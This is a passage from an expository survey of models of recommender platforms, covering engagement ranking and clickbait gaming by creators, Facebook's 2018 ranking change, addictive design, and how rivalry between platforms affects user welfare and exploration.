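If the platform had started with effortless posts, adaptation to engagement ranking would have lowered user welfare from 1 to 0. Because equilibrium welfare is zero when gaming takes no effort, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even though these creators compete as hard as those in the optimistic models.

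Immorlica and colleagues prove that users who all have the same tolerance are always worse off under engagement ranking than under random recommendations, as long as effortless content has some value ($b > 0$). If it has none, users get zero utility under both rules. The choice of rule therefore matters more for friends' holiday photos than for documentaries, which are worth little without effort. When users differ in tolerance, either rule can be better for them. The researchers show this with examples that have two types of user, in a version of the model based on watch time.

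### When gaming becomes more expensive

In the table, making gaming harder lowers quality from 0.67 to 0.14. Competition for the audience limits how much effort is worthwhile for a creator, and effort put into gaming can't go into quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that average quality falls steadily as $\lambda$ rises towards 1, for any number of creators, when users have the same tolerance. They conclude that platforms might improve content by publishing their ranking formulas, because creators waste effort working out secret ones.

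Higher quality does not benefit users if creators use it to make more gaming tolerable. In the example, users' benefit rises slightly, from 0 to 0.08, as gaming becomes harder for creators, because users see less of it.

The theorem also does not extend beyond $\lambda = 1$. Once a unit of gaming takes more effort than a unit of quality, creators can win engagement more easily through quality, so they stop gaming altogether. In the example, average benefit jumps from about 0.33 when $\lambda$ is just below 1 to 1.67 when it is just above. Making gaming somewhat harder may therefore worsen a platform's content, but making it harder still could solve the problem.

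Engagement ranking can even reduce engagement. Suppose users fall into $N$ groups with very different tolerances for gaming. Content with enough gaming to win the most tolerant group drives the others away, so each creator has to pick a group. The creator can then count on only about $1/N$ of the users, so it invests less in quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with free gaming where average quality is at most $1/N$ under engagement ranking and 2/3 under quality ranking. When the number of groups is large enough, total engagement is also lower than it would be under quality ranking. A platform that cared only about engagement would then do better to rank by quality, if it could measure it. When all users have the same tolerance, however, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking.

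### Why effort fades when the platform learns slowly

The platform in the clickbait model knows how each item will perform before showing it. In practice, platforms have little information about a new item and rely partly on how its creator's earlier items performed. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023; published at FORC 2026) studies what creators do when they know that the platform learns in this way.

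In each period one user arrives, and the platform has to choose a creator before it sees that period's content. It uses Hedge, a standard learning algorithm. Hedge usually picks each creator with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\eta \, \times \, (\text{total value of the creator's past content to this user})},$$

and occasionally picks one at random. The learning rate $\eta$ determines how strongly past content affects the choice. EXP3 is a version for platforms that only observe how users respond to the items they were shown. Both algorithms normally use a small learning rate, often one that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ periods, because this keeps the platform's average regret low in the long run. In the optimistic models it helped users when creators learned with low regret. When the platform does so, creators have a reason to stop trying.

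Let $x$ be a creator's effort in some period. It costs $x^c$, with $c > 1$, and a recommendation is worth 1. Creators discount the future, so that a reward one period later is worth only $\delta < 1$ times as much. Effort now cannot affect today's recommendation. It raises the chance of being recommended in each later period by at most $\eta x$, and the total value of those gains is at most

$$\eta x (\delta + \delta^2 + \dots) = \eta x \, \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

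At equilibrium the creator must not be able to gain by making no effort in that period, so the cost $x^c$ cannot exceed this value. Therefore

$$x \le \left( \frac{\eta \, \delta}{1-\delta} \right)^{1/(c-1)}.$$

Effort falls towards zero as the learning rate does. With $c = 2$, $\delta = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1/\sqrt{t}$, effort is at most 0.09 after 10,000 periods and 0.009 after a million. The benefit to users cannot be higher than the effort, so it also falls towards zero. Hu and colleagues prove a looser bound for EXP3, which also goes to zero. Gaming does not contribute to this result, because the platform in the model observes the true value of content to users.

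Simply raising the learning rate creates problems of its own, since a symmetric equilibrium without randomization may no longer exist. Hu and colleagues instead add a rule that the platform permanently stops recommending any creator whose effort falls below a threshold. Suppose there are $n$ creators, who each get a share $1/n$ of the recommendations, and the threshold is $x$. A creator who makes no effort saves $x^c$ now but loses a profit of $1/n - x^c$ in every later period. The two are equal when

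$$x^c = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\left(\frac{1}{n} - x^c\right), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = \left(\frac{\delta}{n}\right)^{1/c}.$$

If the platform sets the threshold slightly below this level, all creators meet it in every period except the last, when missing it no longer hurts them. If the threshold is too high, they prefer to shirk once and be dropped.

With $c = 2$ and $\delta = 0.9$, ten creators would sustain an effort of about 0.3 each, but a hundred would sustain only 0.095, because each has a smaller audience to lose. A more elaborate algorithm avoids this by setting each creator a separate standard aimed at a particular part of the audience. The platform then assigns users according to these standards rather than the content, and drops any creator who falls short. Welfare no longer declines as the number of creators grows. If there are at least as many creators as types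 of user, welfare approaches the highest level any algorithm could achieve as $c$ grows.

These remedies require the platform to observe the quality of everything creators make, including items it has not shown to anyone. Hu and colleagues leave open whether punishment works when the platform sees only the responses to its own recommendations. If the platform had to base the threshold on engagement, creators could meet it by gaming. Hu and colleagues also doubt that real platforms run exactly these algorithms. A service that can judge a video from its content, or from the reactions of its first few hundred viewers, rewards effort much sooner than Hedge does, so the argument that effort fades is weaker for such a service.

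### When users and creators shape each other

Both models treat users' tastes as fixed. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, let tastes change as well. Users and creators are vectors of length 1, and a user likes content if the angle between them is less than 90°. After each recommendation, the user's tastes move a little towards content they like and away from content they dislike:

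$$u_{\text{new}} \propto u + \eta_u f(v, u)\, v,$$

where $u$ is the user, $v$ is the creator, $\eta_u$ is the speed of change, and $f$ is positive if the user likes the content and negative if not. With a total step of 0.1, a user at 60° to the content moves to about 55°, and a user at 120° moves to about 125°. Creators follow a similar rule, moving towards the viewers who liked their content and away from those who disliked it.

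Lin and colleagues prove that if every creator has some chance of reaching every user, and neither creators nor users change too fast, then from almost any starting point they all end up in one cluster or in two directly opposite ones. This is true however many dimensions taste has. Two opposite clusters last once formed, because a user who sees content from the other cluster dislikes it and would move away from it, but is already as far away as possible.

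The proof shows that from almost any state, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to such clusters. Each step has a positive probability, so the whole sequence must happen eventually. That could take an extremely long time, and the theorem gives no estimate. But in simulations with 50 creators, 100 users and ten dimensions of taste, the creators had almost completely lined up within 1,000 steps.

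Platforms often try to increase variety by showing some items at random or by giving a bonus to items unlike those a user has seen recently. Neither measure prevents the clusters, because both leave every creator with some chance of reaching every user. They can even speed up clustering, because creators shown to the same broad mix of people get pulled in the same direction, while creators with separate audiences get pulled apart. In tests based on MovieLens ratings, a larger bonus for variety made the clustering worse.

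Top-$k$ truncation works better. The platform considers only the $k$ creators who best match a user and never shows the others. Stable arrangements with up to $n/k$ clusters then exist, which means ten clusters for 50 creators and $k = 5$, although the theory doesn't guarantee that creators will find them. In the simulations, truncation had a large effect:

| Creators considered for each user | Alignment among creators | Variety of recommendations to each user |
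|---|---|---|
| 50 (all) | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

An alignment of 1 means that all creators are either identical or exact opposites. Fifty randomly chosen directions would have an alignment of about 0.27, so with $k = 1$ the creators stayed as spread out as random directions would be.

The drawback is that each user sees only one kind of content, even though the platform as a whole offers plenty of variety. How much users lose in these clusters is hard to judge, because their tastes have changed to suit what they were shown. Lin and colleagues found less polarization when some parts of users' tastes could not change, and suggest this as one reason why real platforms are less polarized than the theorem predicts. The creators in their model follow a mechanical rule instead of choosing the most profitable content, so the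 clusters are not an equilibrium in the usual sense.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions" between people, as Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments were likely to lose the most distribution.

In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported how Facebook weighted interactions. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment or reshare 30. Facebook cited research suggesting that passive viewing was bad for people as a reason for the change, and it was also worried about a decline in comments and original posts during 2017.

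Fortune (2018) reported in January that time spent on the site had fallen by roughly 5%. Facebook had given up some of that time to get more of another kind of engagement. In company tests that August, the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users.

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that under the new formula divisive posts were spreading while news videos and articles on self-care and animals struggled. One BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

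Political parties gave similar accounts to Facebook researchers who visited Europe. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to rely on these attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard comparable complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

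Outside data only partly support the parties' complaints. The Washington Post (2021) asked Sotrender, a Polish analytics firm, to examine public posts by the country's major parties. Negative posts became more likely to receive many shares after 2018, as the complaints would suggest. But the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the main page of the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018. The firm looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' campaigning took place elsewhere. The evidence that the formula rewarded negativity is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much each party changed.

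As in the clickbait model, provocation was an easy way to earn the actions with the highest weights. Facebook's surveys in the summer of 2018 found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. But according to an internal memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, so the change had some of its intended effect. A company spokesman denied that a ranking change could be the source of the world's divisions, but the publishers and parties were making a smaller claim than that.

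Facebook later revised the formula. In spring 2020 it reduced the boost for civic and health posts that people were likely to pass along a chain of reshares. In earlier tests, this change had limited the spread of false content. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version but would not launch it if it noticeably reduced interactions. By October 2020, Facebook had also cut the value of the angry emoji from its original five points to zero.

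The formula's effects on news reversed more than once after that. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) covers 5.2 million posts by 40 news organizations. Reactions to these posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to non-news pages rose. When Facebook stopped suppressing news in 2025, reactions to news recovered, especially for low-quality sources.

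### Experiments on engagement ranking

Experiments can separate the effect of ranking from other political influences. For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small news site where people chose an article from a ranked list and could then "highlight" it, which was similar to liking or sharing it. Each click moved the article up the list for later visitors, and a highlight could move it up much further. In the strongest setting of their model, one highlighted click counted as much as 101 ordinary ones.

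People with extreme views highlighted more often than moderates. When the site rewarded highlights and personalized the list for left, centre and right, articles popular with these people rose to the top, and moderates then read more of them. On average, people read more extreme articles than on a neutral version of the site, and the gap between what the left and the right read was wider. The experiment with people changed the reward and the personalization together, so only simulations show what each does separately. The experiment measured what people read, not whether their opinions changed.

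Nobody rewrote the articles in response to the ranking. The experiment therefore shows that engagement ranking can change what people see even when the content is fixed. It also shows how much the ranking would reward certain content if creators were free to make more of it. The Facebook case provides some evidence that creators do make more of the content that the ranking rewards.

In a larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to re-rank the feeds of desktop users on three platforms for six months around the 2024 US election. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five alternative algorithms. The alternatives reduced polarization without lowering engagement. They had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and participants reported more negative experiences on social media. Too few users were affected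 to give creators a reason to change their posts, so the long-run effect of such a ranking could be larger or smaller.

### The objection that engagement also tracks value

People often comment on, share and finish things because they value them. Facebook defended its 2018 algorithm change along these lines, saying in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* that it aimed to "improve people's experience by prioritizing posts that inspire interactions". If engagement is a reasonable guide to value, a platform that maximizes it should serve users reasonably well.

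In the simplest version of the clickbait model, quality counts for as much as gaming in the engagement score. With two creators and free gaming, engagement is $1 + 2q$, so it is perfectly correlated with quality, and ranking posts by either gives the same order. Users still get no benefit, because every gain in quality comes with an equal increase in gaming. A correlation between engagement and quality among existing posts therefore cannot show that engagement ranking is good for users. Showing that would require knowing what creators would have made under a different ranking rule.

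A better reply is that gaming may not be easier than improving quality. Platforms already penalize some forms of gaming. X gives negative weights to blocks and reports, and Mosseri said in his announcement that Facebook would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting. If such penalties made a unit of engagement harder to win by gaming than by quality, the model would predict the good outcome in the last row of the table. Facebook's experience suggests that this is difficult to achieve. Its penalty for "engagement bait" was in force throughout 2018, but a post that started a real argument about race still earned 30-point comments without asking for them.

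The model may also understate the harm from engagement ranking. It assumes that users know how much they will benefit from an item before they open it, and that they skip anything that would leave them worse off. People who discover only afterwards that a video wasted their time can end up worse off than if they had skipped it. Even for users who choose perfectly, the benefit at equilibrium depends on when they would leave, because creators keep adding gaming until users reach that point. Creators can therefore add more gaming when a platform makes itself harder to put down, and less when users have a good alternative elsewhere.

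## The view that rivalry between platforms harms users

In several models, users are worse off with two platforms than with one because the platforms compete for their time. Each platform can try to win back time spent on its rival with features that hold attention at the expense of enjoyment. In other models, rivals avoid experiments that would improve their recommendations later, because users would leave in the meantime. Rivalry may also protect users, since a good alternative elsewhere limits how much gaming they will put up with.

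None of these models includes strategic creators. The platform either directly sets how addictive or harmful its service is, or chooses from a fixed stock of content. The models therefore measure $W(\text{fixed}, m) - W(\text{fixed}, 1)$ in the earlier notation, not the effect of rivalry once creators respond to it.

### Addictive features as a way to take time from rivals

In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model platforms that earn money from users' time and choose how addictive to be. In their model, a more addictive service is less worthwhile to join but harder to stop using. Possible examples of addictive features are infinite scrolling, intrusive notifications and feeds of low-quality content that people tend to watch anyway.

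Let $a_k$ be the time a user spends on platform $k$ and $d_k$ the platform's addictiveness. The user gets

$$\sum_k u(a_k, d_k) - C\Big(\sum_k a_k\Big), \qquad \sum_k a_k \le A,$$

where the sums run over the platforms the user has joined, $C$ is the cost of giving up other activities, and $A$ is the total time available. More time on a platform raises $u$, with diminishing returns. A higher $d$ lowers $u$ but raises the value of each extra minute, $\partial u / \partial a$. The platforms choose their levels of $d$ at the same moment. The user sees them, joins any number of platforms, and divides up the time. Each platform's revenue is the time it gets.

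Although this is a model of addiction, its user is rational. Ichihashi and Kim suggest thinking of the user as one person at two moments. When deciding whether to install an app, the user knows how it will affect them. Later, when holding the phone, they decide only whether to keep scrolling. Users can protect themselves by staying off a platform, but not by joining it and using it in moderation.

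A convenient example is

$$u(a, d) = 1 - e^{-(a-d)}.$$

Here $d$ is the time a user must spend on the platform to break even. Someone who joins a platform with $d = 0.2$ and leaves immediately is worse off than someone who never joined. The value of an extra minute is $e^{-(a-d)}$, which rises with $d$.

### One platform and two platforms with scarce attention

Suppose the user has one unit of time and gives up almost nothing by spending it. With a single platform and $d = 0$, the user already spends the whole unit there. Addictive features cannot increase that time, so the platform doesn't use them, and the user gets $1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63$.

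With two platforms, the user divides the time so that the last minute on each is worth the same. This means $a_1 - d_1 = a_2 - d_2$, and since the two times add up to 1,

$$a_1 = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}.$$

If both platforms start with addictiveness $d = 0$, each gets half a unit. If the first then raises its $d$ to 0.1, its share rises to 0.55. The user dislikes the change but stays, because using both platforms is still worth about 0.72, compared with 0.63 for using only the second. The second platform has the same incentive, so both keep raising $d$ as long as the user will stay on both.

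They stop when the user is indifferent between using both platforms and spending the whole unit on one:

$$2\,u\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, d\right) = u(1, d), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e^{d} = \frac{1}{2e^{-1/2} - e^{-1}} \approx 1.18.$$

At equilibrium $d$ is therefore about 0.17 and the user gets about 0.56, less than with one platform. If both platforms had stayed at $d = 0$, the user would have got 0.79. The platforms don't gain from the addictive features, since each gets half a unit of time with or without them. Ichihashi and Kim compare this to the overuse of common land, with attention as the shared resource.

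The result doesn't depend on this particular formula. Two platforms always choose a positive $d$ at equilibrium, and the user is always indifferent between keeping both and keeping one, so with two platforms the user gets exactly what a single platform with that positive $d$ would provide. If time is so scarce that a monopolist would choose $d = 0$, the monopolist must be better for the user.

The same argument does not rule out gains from a third platform, because the user's alternative is then two platforms rather than one. Solving the indifference condition for other numbers of platforms gives:

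| Platforms | Addictiveness of each | User's benefit | Benefit if all kept $d = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.168 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.066 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

In this example, three platforms are better for the user than one, partly because of variety: a user gets more from a third of a unit on each of three services than from a whole unit on one. To separate variety from rivalry, Ichihashi and Kim also compare competing platforms with the same platforms run jointly for maximum profit. The last column of the table shows the joint outcome, because a single owner would have no reason to shift time from one platform to another. By this comparison, rivalry hurts the user in every row after the first, but the harm shrinks as the number of platforms grows.

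The conclusion that one platform can be better than two also depends on how the monopolist breaks ties. In the example, it would get the same amount of the user's time from $d = 0$ as from somewhat higher levels, and the model assumes that it chooses the level the user prefers. If it chose the highest level the user would tolerate, rivalry would help even when time is scarce. The assumption is unnecessary if addictive features cost something to develop, because a monopolist that gains nothing from them then has a reason not to build them.

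Multihoming matters more. If users could join only one platform, the platforms would compete to be the one they chose, and $d$ would fall to zero. The harm arises because social media users typically keep several apps, so a platform can take users' time from a rival without persuading anyone to delete the rival's app.

For rivalry to harm users, the features must also be bad for them. If a feature, such as a better search function, makes a service both more enjoyable and more absorbing, competing platforms provide more of it than jointly run ones would, and users gain.

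### When attention is plentiful

A monopolist behaves worse when users have time to spare. Suppose that each unit of time now costs the user 0.5, in other activities given up. On a single platform with $d = 0$, the user would stop after about 0.69 units. If more time is available, the monopolist can use addictive features to get it, and it raises $d$ until it either has all of the user's time or has made the service barely worth joining. A user with a second platform to turn to would leave before that point. The outcome depends on the time available:

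| Time available | $d$ with one platform | User's net benefit | $d$ with two platforms | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 2 or more | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |

Two platforms are worse for the user than one if the user has less than about 0.81 units of time, and better if the user has more. In the last row, the user has enough time for both platforms, so they don't compete for it and each behaves like a monopolist.

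In the model, whether rivalry harms users therefore depends on whether addictive features mainly lengthen the total time people spend on platforms or mainly change how they divide it. If total time hardly responds, because people have little left to give or because the features are too weak to extract more, rivalry is likely to do harm. If the extra time comes mainly from sleep or time with friends, a monopolist already has a strong incentive to be addictive, and a rival may restrain it.

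When addictive features are costly to develop, competition can also harm users who have plenty of time. Ichihashi and Kim prove that if the cost is high enough, competing platforms choose more addictiveness than jointly run ones would, however much time users have. The cost leads a joint owner to stop adding addictiveness well before users would consider leaving. The risk of losing users therefore no longer restrains any platform, but competing platforms still have an incentive to take time from each other. In that case, the platforms would also earn more if they could all agree to cap addictiveness.

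### The effect of a usage limit

A limit on total screen time works in the model by making time scarce. When the user has ample time and a time cost of 0.5 per unit, two platforms choose $d = 0.31$ and the user's net benefit is zero. A limit of 0.55 units across both platforms cuts $d$ to 0.06 and raises the net benefit to 0.11.

The same policy harms users if their time was already scarce. In the case with one unit of time and no cost, a limit of 0.5 reduces $d$ from 0.17 to 0.05, but the user's benefit falls from 0.56 to 0.36 because half of the time is gone. Ichihashi and Kim prove that some limit helps whenever users were not using all the time they had. But when there are several platforms, a limit on total time never brings $d$ to zero, however tight it is, because the platforms still compete over how the user divides the remaining time.

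A separate limit for each platform would do better. If users with ample time could spend at most 0.69 units on each platform, neither platform could gain from addictive features, and each user's net benefit would be 0.31. Individuals have little reason to adopt such limits, since one person's restraint doesn't change how a platform designs its service for everyone.

Charging for the service also removes the incentive to be addictive. With one unit of costless time, two subscription services would both choose $d = 0$ and charge about 0.15 each. This would leave the user with 0.48, less than the 0.56 from the free but addictive services. When services are addictive, a user who drops one benefits a lot from the extra time on the other, which strengthens the user's threat to leave. The difference is larger with a single platform, because a subscription monopolist takes the whole benefit in fees,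 while a free one leaves the user with 0.63.

### Users who do not foresee the harm

Ichihashi and Kim assume that users know what they are joining. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and makes the platforms unequal. An incumbent platform faces an entrant whose service is less appealing at any given level of harm, perhaps because it has less data on users. Each platform chooses $h$, the share of its feed given to harmful content, meaning content that makes people spend longer on the platform and leaves them worse off.

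A share $\rho$ of users are foresighted. They take the harm into account and join whichever platform is better for them, or neither. The rest, who are naive, ignore the harm, and harmful content never makes a platform less attractive to them. In the main version of the model, each user joins at most one platform.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, a user of the incumbent gets a true benefit of $10 - 15h + h^2$ and spends $2(3 + h)$ units of time there, where $h$ is the share of harmful content in the feed. As the feed goes from no harmful content to only harmful content, the user's benefit falls from 10 to $-4$ and their time on the platform rises from 6 units to 8.

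An incumbent with no rival has two sensible options. It can set $h$ at 0.70, where foresighted users just break even, and get 7.4 units of time from every user. Or it can set $h = 1$, lose the foresighted users, and get 8 units from each naive one. The second option yields more time if $8(1-\rho) > 7.4$, that is, if fewer than 7.5% of users are foresighted.

The entrant, with no harmful content, could offer users a benefit of 3.25. To keep foresighted users, the incumbent must now match this by cutting $h$ to 0.46, which gives it only 6.93 units of time per user. It does better by giving up on foresighted users whenever $8(1-\rho) > 6.93$, or when fewer than 13.4% of users are foresighted. Rivalry therefore makes the incumbent limit harmful content in fewer cases, because doing so now earns it less user time.

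| Foresighted users | Incumbent alone | Incumbent and entrant | Effect of rivalry on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7.5% | $h = 1$; naive users get $-4$, the others stay away | Incumbent $h = 1$, entrant $h = 0.18$; naive users get $-4$, the others 0 | None |
| 7.5% to 13.4% | $h = 0.70$; everyone gets 0 | Both randomize; incumbent mostly at $h = 1$ | Harmful |
| Above 13.4% | $h = 0.70$; everyone gets 0 | Incumbent $h = 0.46$ and keeps everyone; all get 3.25 | Beneficial |

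In the middle range, no fixed choice is stable. If the incumbent always showed only harmful content, the entrant could show more of it too, and the incumbent could then easily win back the foresighted users. Both platforms therefore randomize, and the equilibrium conditions imply that the incumbent shows only harmful content at least about 89% of the time. Naive users, who are the large majority, do much worse than they would under a monopoly.

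Banchio and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for other numbers, as long as the incumbent's advantage is large enough to keep naive users. Rivalry has no effect when few users are foresighted and helps when many are. It harms users when the foresighted share is just above the lower threshold, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the harm extends across the whole middle range, as it does in this example.

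### Why leaving a harmful platform can make things worse

In this model, people who move from a dominant platform to a healthier rival make the platform they left more harmful instead of disciplining it. Once the foresighted users have gone, the incumbent is left with people who don't react to harmful content, so it shows them as much as it can. The entrant can then add harmful content until its own users barely benefit from staying, because they no longer have an acceptable alternative.

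Banchio and colleagues prove that user welfare is higher in any equilibrium where everyone stays with the incumbent than in any where some users join the entrant. Rivalry helps users most when the entrant is a credible threat but attracts nobody, as in the last row of the table.

The same mechanism complicates policies meant to help entrants, such as rules that let users take their data with them. When very few users are foresighted, a better entrant keeps the extra value for itself by showing more harmful content. When more users are foresighted, a stronger entrant helps them up to a point. In a variant of the example with 10% foresighted users, the incumbent cuts its harmful share to 0.60 as the entrant improves. If the entrant improves further, exploiting naive users becomes more profitable for the incumbent, and the average amount of harmful content on both platforms jumps.

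Banchio and colleagues show that when users can multihome, only naive users join both platforms at equilibrium, and no user gets a positive benefit. If the platforms are equally good and enough users are foresighted, however, there is an equilibrium in which neither platform shows any harmful content.

The share of foresighted users is hard to measure. Banchio and colleagues cite a finding by Sagioglou and Greitemeyer (2014) that people expect to feel better after using Facebook but feel worse. This fits the idea that many people are naive, but it does not show whether foresighted users make up 5% of the audience or 20%. In the example, that difference determines whether rivalry is useless or beneficial.

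Software that compares platforms for the user might make up for a lack of foresight. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026), users draw on items from several platforms, and each platform reports on the value of its own. The change in a user's benefit compared with staying on the original platform is

$$\Delta U = \text{Gain} - \text{Distortion},$$

where the gain comes from choosing among more items with accurate information, and the distortion from platforms' strategic reports. If nothing checks the reports' credibility, it is an equilibrium for every platform to push its reports as far as the model allows. The equilibrium is a weak one, meaning that a platform would not gain by holding back but might not lose either, and the theorem does not show that platforms would actually end up there. It does suggest that a wider choice helps users only as far as they, or their software,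 can tell good offers from inflated ones.

### Why rivals experiment less

Rivalry can also affect how well platforms learn which items are worth recommending. A platform has to show an unfamiliar item to someone to find out whether it is good, and that person may get a worse recommendation than usual. Computer scientists call this exploration and study it with "multi-armed bandits", problems in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality and sees only the results of the options it tries.

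Suppose a platform has a familiar video that gives each user a benefit of 0.6. It also has a new video whose benefit is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2, and showing it once reveals which. The new video's expected benefit is only 0.55, so a "greedy" platform, which always shows whatever looks best now, would never try it. With 100 users, a greedy platform provides a total benefit of 60. A platform that tests the new video on the first user and then shows everyone else the better of the two provides 74.8 on average.

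Now suppose two platforms compete, and each user chooses the one with the higher expected benefit. If one platform plans to test the new video on its first visitor, that visitor can expect 0.55 there and 0.6 at the greedy rival, and so chooses the rival. The next user faces the same choice, because the first platform has learned nothing. That platform never gets a visitor to test the video on, so everyone watches the familiar one.

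Mansour, Slivkins and Wu (2017) began the study of this kind of competition in *Competing bandits*, and Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) combined its theorems with simulations in *Competing Bandits*. They prove that if one platform is greedy and the other makes a non-greedy choice at some step, the greedy platform gets every user from then on, and that the only equilibrium is for both to be greedy. The proof assumes that users know both algorithms and always pick the better offer, however small the difference. *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* (2019) similarly finds that two competing players explore less than one player alone, in a different game where each player cares only about doing better than the other.

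In the simulations, users know less. They choose the platform whose last 100 users had the better average experience. Each platform has ten options to learn about, and 2,000 users arrive over time. Aridor and colleagues tested the greedy algorithm against Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best.

When option quality varied widely and each platform started with data from only 20 users, the exploring platform won 31% of the market. Users stopped switching after 68 arrivals on average, because the platform that fell behind also lost the data it needed to catch up. When both platforms started with data from 250 users, the exploring one won 72%. It also won 68% with little initial data when one option was good and the other nine were equally mediocre, so that experimenting sacrificed little quality. Exploring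 therefore puts a platform at a disadvantage early on, which matters most for young platforms and for established ones trying something new.

In these simulations, Aridor and colleagues assume that a monopolist also chooses the greedy algorithm, since its users have nowhere else to go and the simpler method is cheaper to run. Under that assumption, user welfare was about the same with one platform as with two, and adding more greedy platforms did not improve it. Rivalry does worse than monopoly only if the monopolist has some reason to explore, such as profiting from users' long-term satisfaction.

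Users did best when one platform had a head start. It could explore while it had the market to itself, and by the time a rival arrived, it had better data and a better reputation. These advantages also made it hard to displace. In the setting with widely varying quality, an incumbent that used Thompson sampling and had a head start of 200 users kept at least 88% of the later market.

A platform also benefits from exploring when some users choose platforms out of habit or at random, because these users keep supplying data even when it performs poorly. With 10% of users choosing at random, the exploring platform had less than half of the market after 2,000 users, but 76% after 10,000. Aridor and colleagues conclude that moderate competition encourages better algorithms than very fierce competition or none.

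### When less exploration is what users want

Each user in these bandit models visits only once, so an experiment can worsen their experience, but they never benefit from its results. *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) instead models a single user who returns repeatedly, moves freely between two platforms, and benefits from what each has learned.

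A platform can recommend mainstream content, which the user likes with a known probability, or one of two kinds of niche content. The user prefers one kind, but neither the user nor the platform knows for certain which it is. Suppose the user likes mainstream content 70% of the time, the right niche 80% and the wrong niche 20%. A platform that considers only the next recommendation should offer niche content when it is at least 83% sure which kind is right. Because only niche recommendations reveal which kind the user prefers, a platform that also considers later recommendations should be willing to offer niche content when it is less sure.

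How much rivalry harms users depends on how patient users and platforms are. A monopolist with a discount rate of 1 offers niche content once it is 64% sure. Rivals have to use the user's discount rate instead of their own, because an impatient user who gets too many experiments switches platforms. If the user discounts the future five times as fast, each rival waits until it is 76% sure. Rivals therefore explore less than a monopolist when users are less patient than platforms, and more when users are more patient.

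Cao and colleagues prove that the rivals' recommendations, despite involving less exploration, are the best possible by the user's own standards, whereas the monopolist experiments more than an impatient user would like. Using that standard assumes that users' impatience reflects what is good for them. If people are impatient like Banchio and colleagues' naive users, and later wish they had put up with a few odd recommendations, rivalry satisfies a preference they come to regret.

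Rivalry harms users more clearly when it discourages platforms from building a forward-looking algorithm. As users become very impatient, the extra revenue from such an algorithm shrinks to zero for competing platforms but not for a monopolist. Competing platforms then have little reason to build one, even though it would always benefit their users. A monopolist has more reason to build one, but if users are impatient enough, its algorithm leaves them worse off than a simpler one would.

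## The view that rivalry between platforms protects users

A platform earns nothing from people who go elsewhere, so competing platforms should have to offer users something worth staying for. In the clickbait example, the user got nothing from engagement ranking and would have done better with random or quality ranking. A single platform could rank by engagement and still keep the user, who had no better option. If a second platform used either of the other rules, the user would gain by moving, and the first platform would have to change its ranking or lose its audience. This argument assumes that creators tailor content to each platform separately, and that users can tell which platform is better and will move to it.

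In some models of addictive and harmful platforms, a rival can help users, for example when they have time to spare or when enough of them foresee the harm. The strongest version of the view is that two platforms are enough to give users the best possible service. This resembles a well-known result in economics, in which two sellers of identical goods undercut each other's prices until neither makes a profit.

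### Two platforms competing for one user

In *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022) ask whether this result holds for platforms that learn from their users. In their model, two platforms each commit to a bandit algorithm, and then each user picks one platform and stays with it. The platforms try to attract as many users as possible. Each user wants the highest total benefit over all their visits, so they may accept an experimental recommendation now if it improves later ones.

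Let $R_A(n)$ be the benefit each user gets from algorithm $A$ when $n$ users share the platform, and let $R(n)$ be the benefit from the best algorithm for that number of users. With a single user, rivalry ensures that the user gets exactly $R(1)$ at equilibrium, because if both platforms offered less, either could win the user by switching to the best algorithm.

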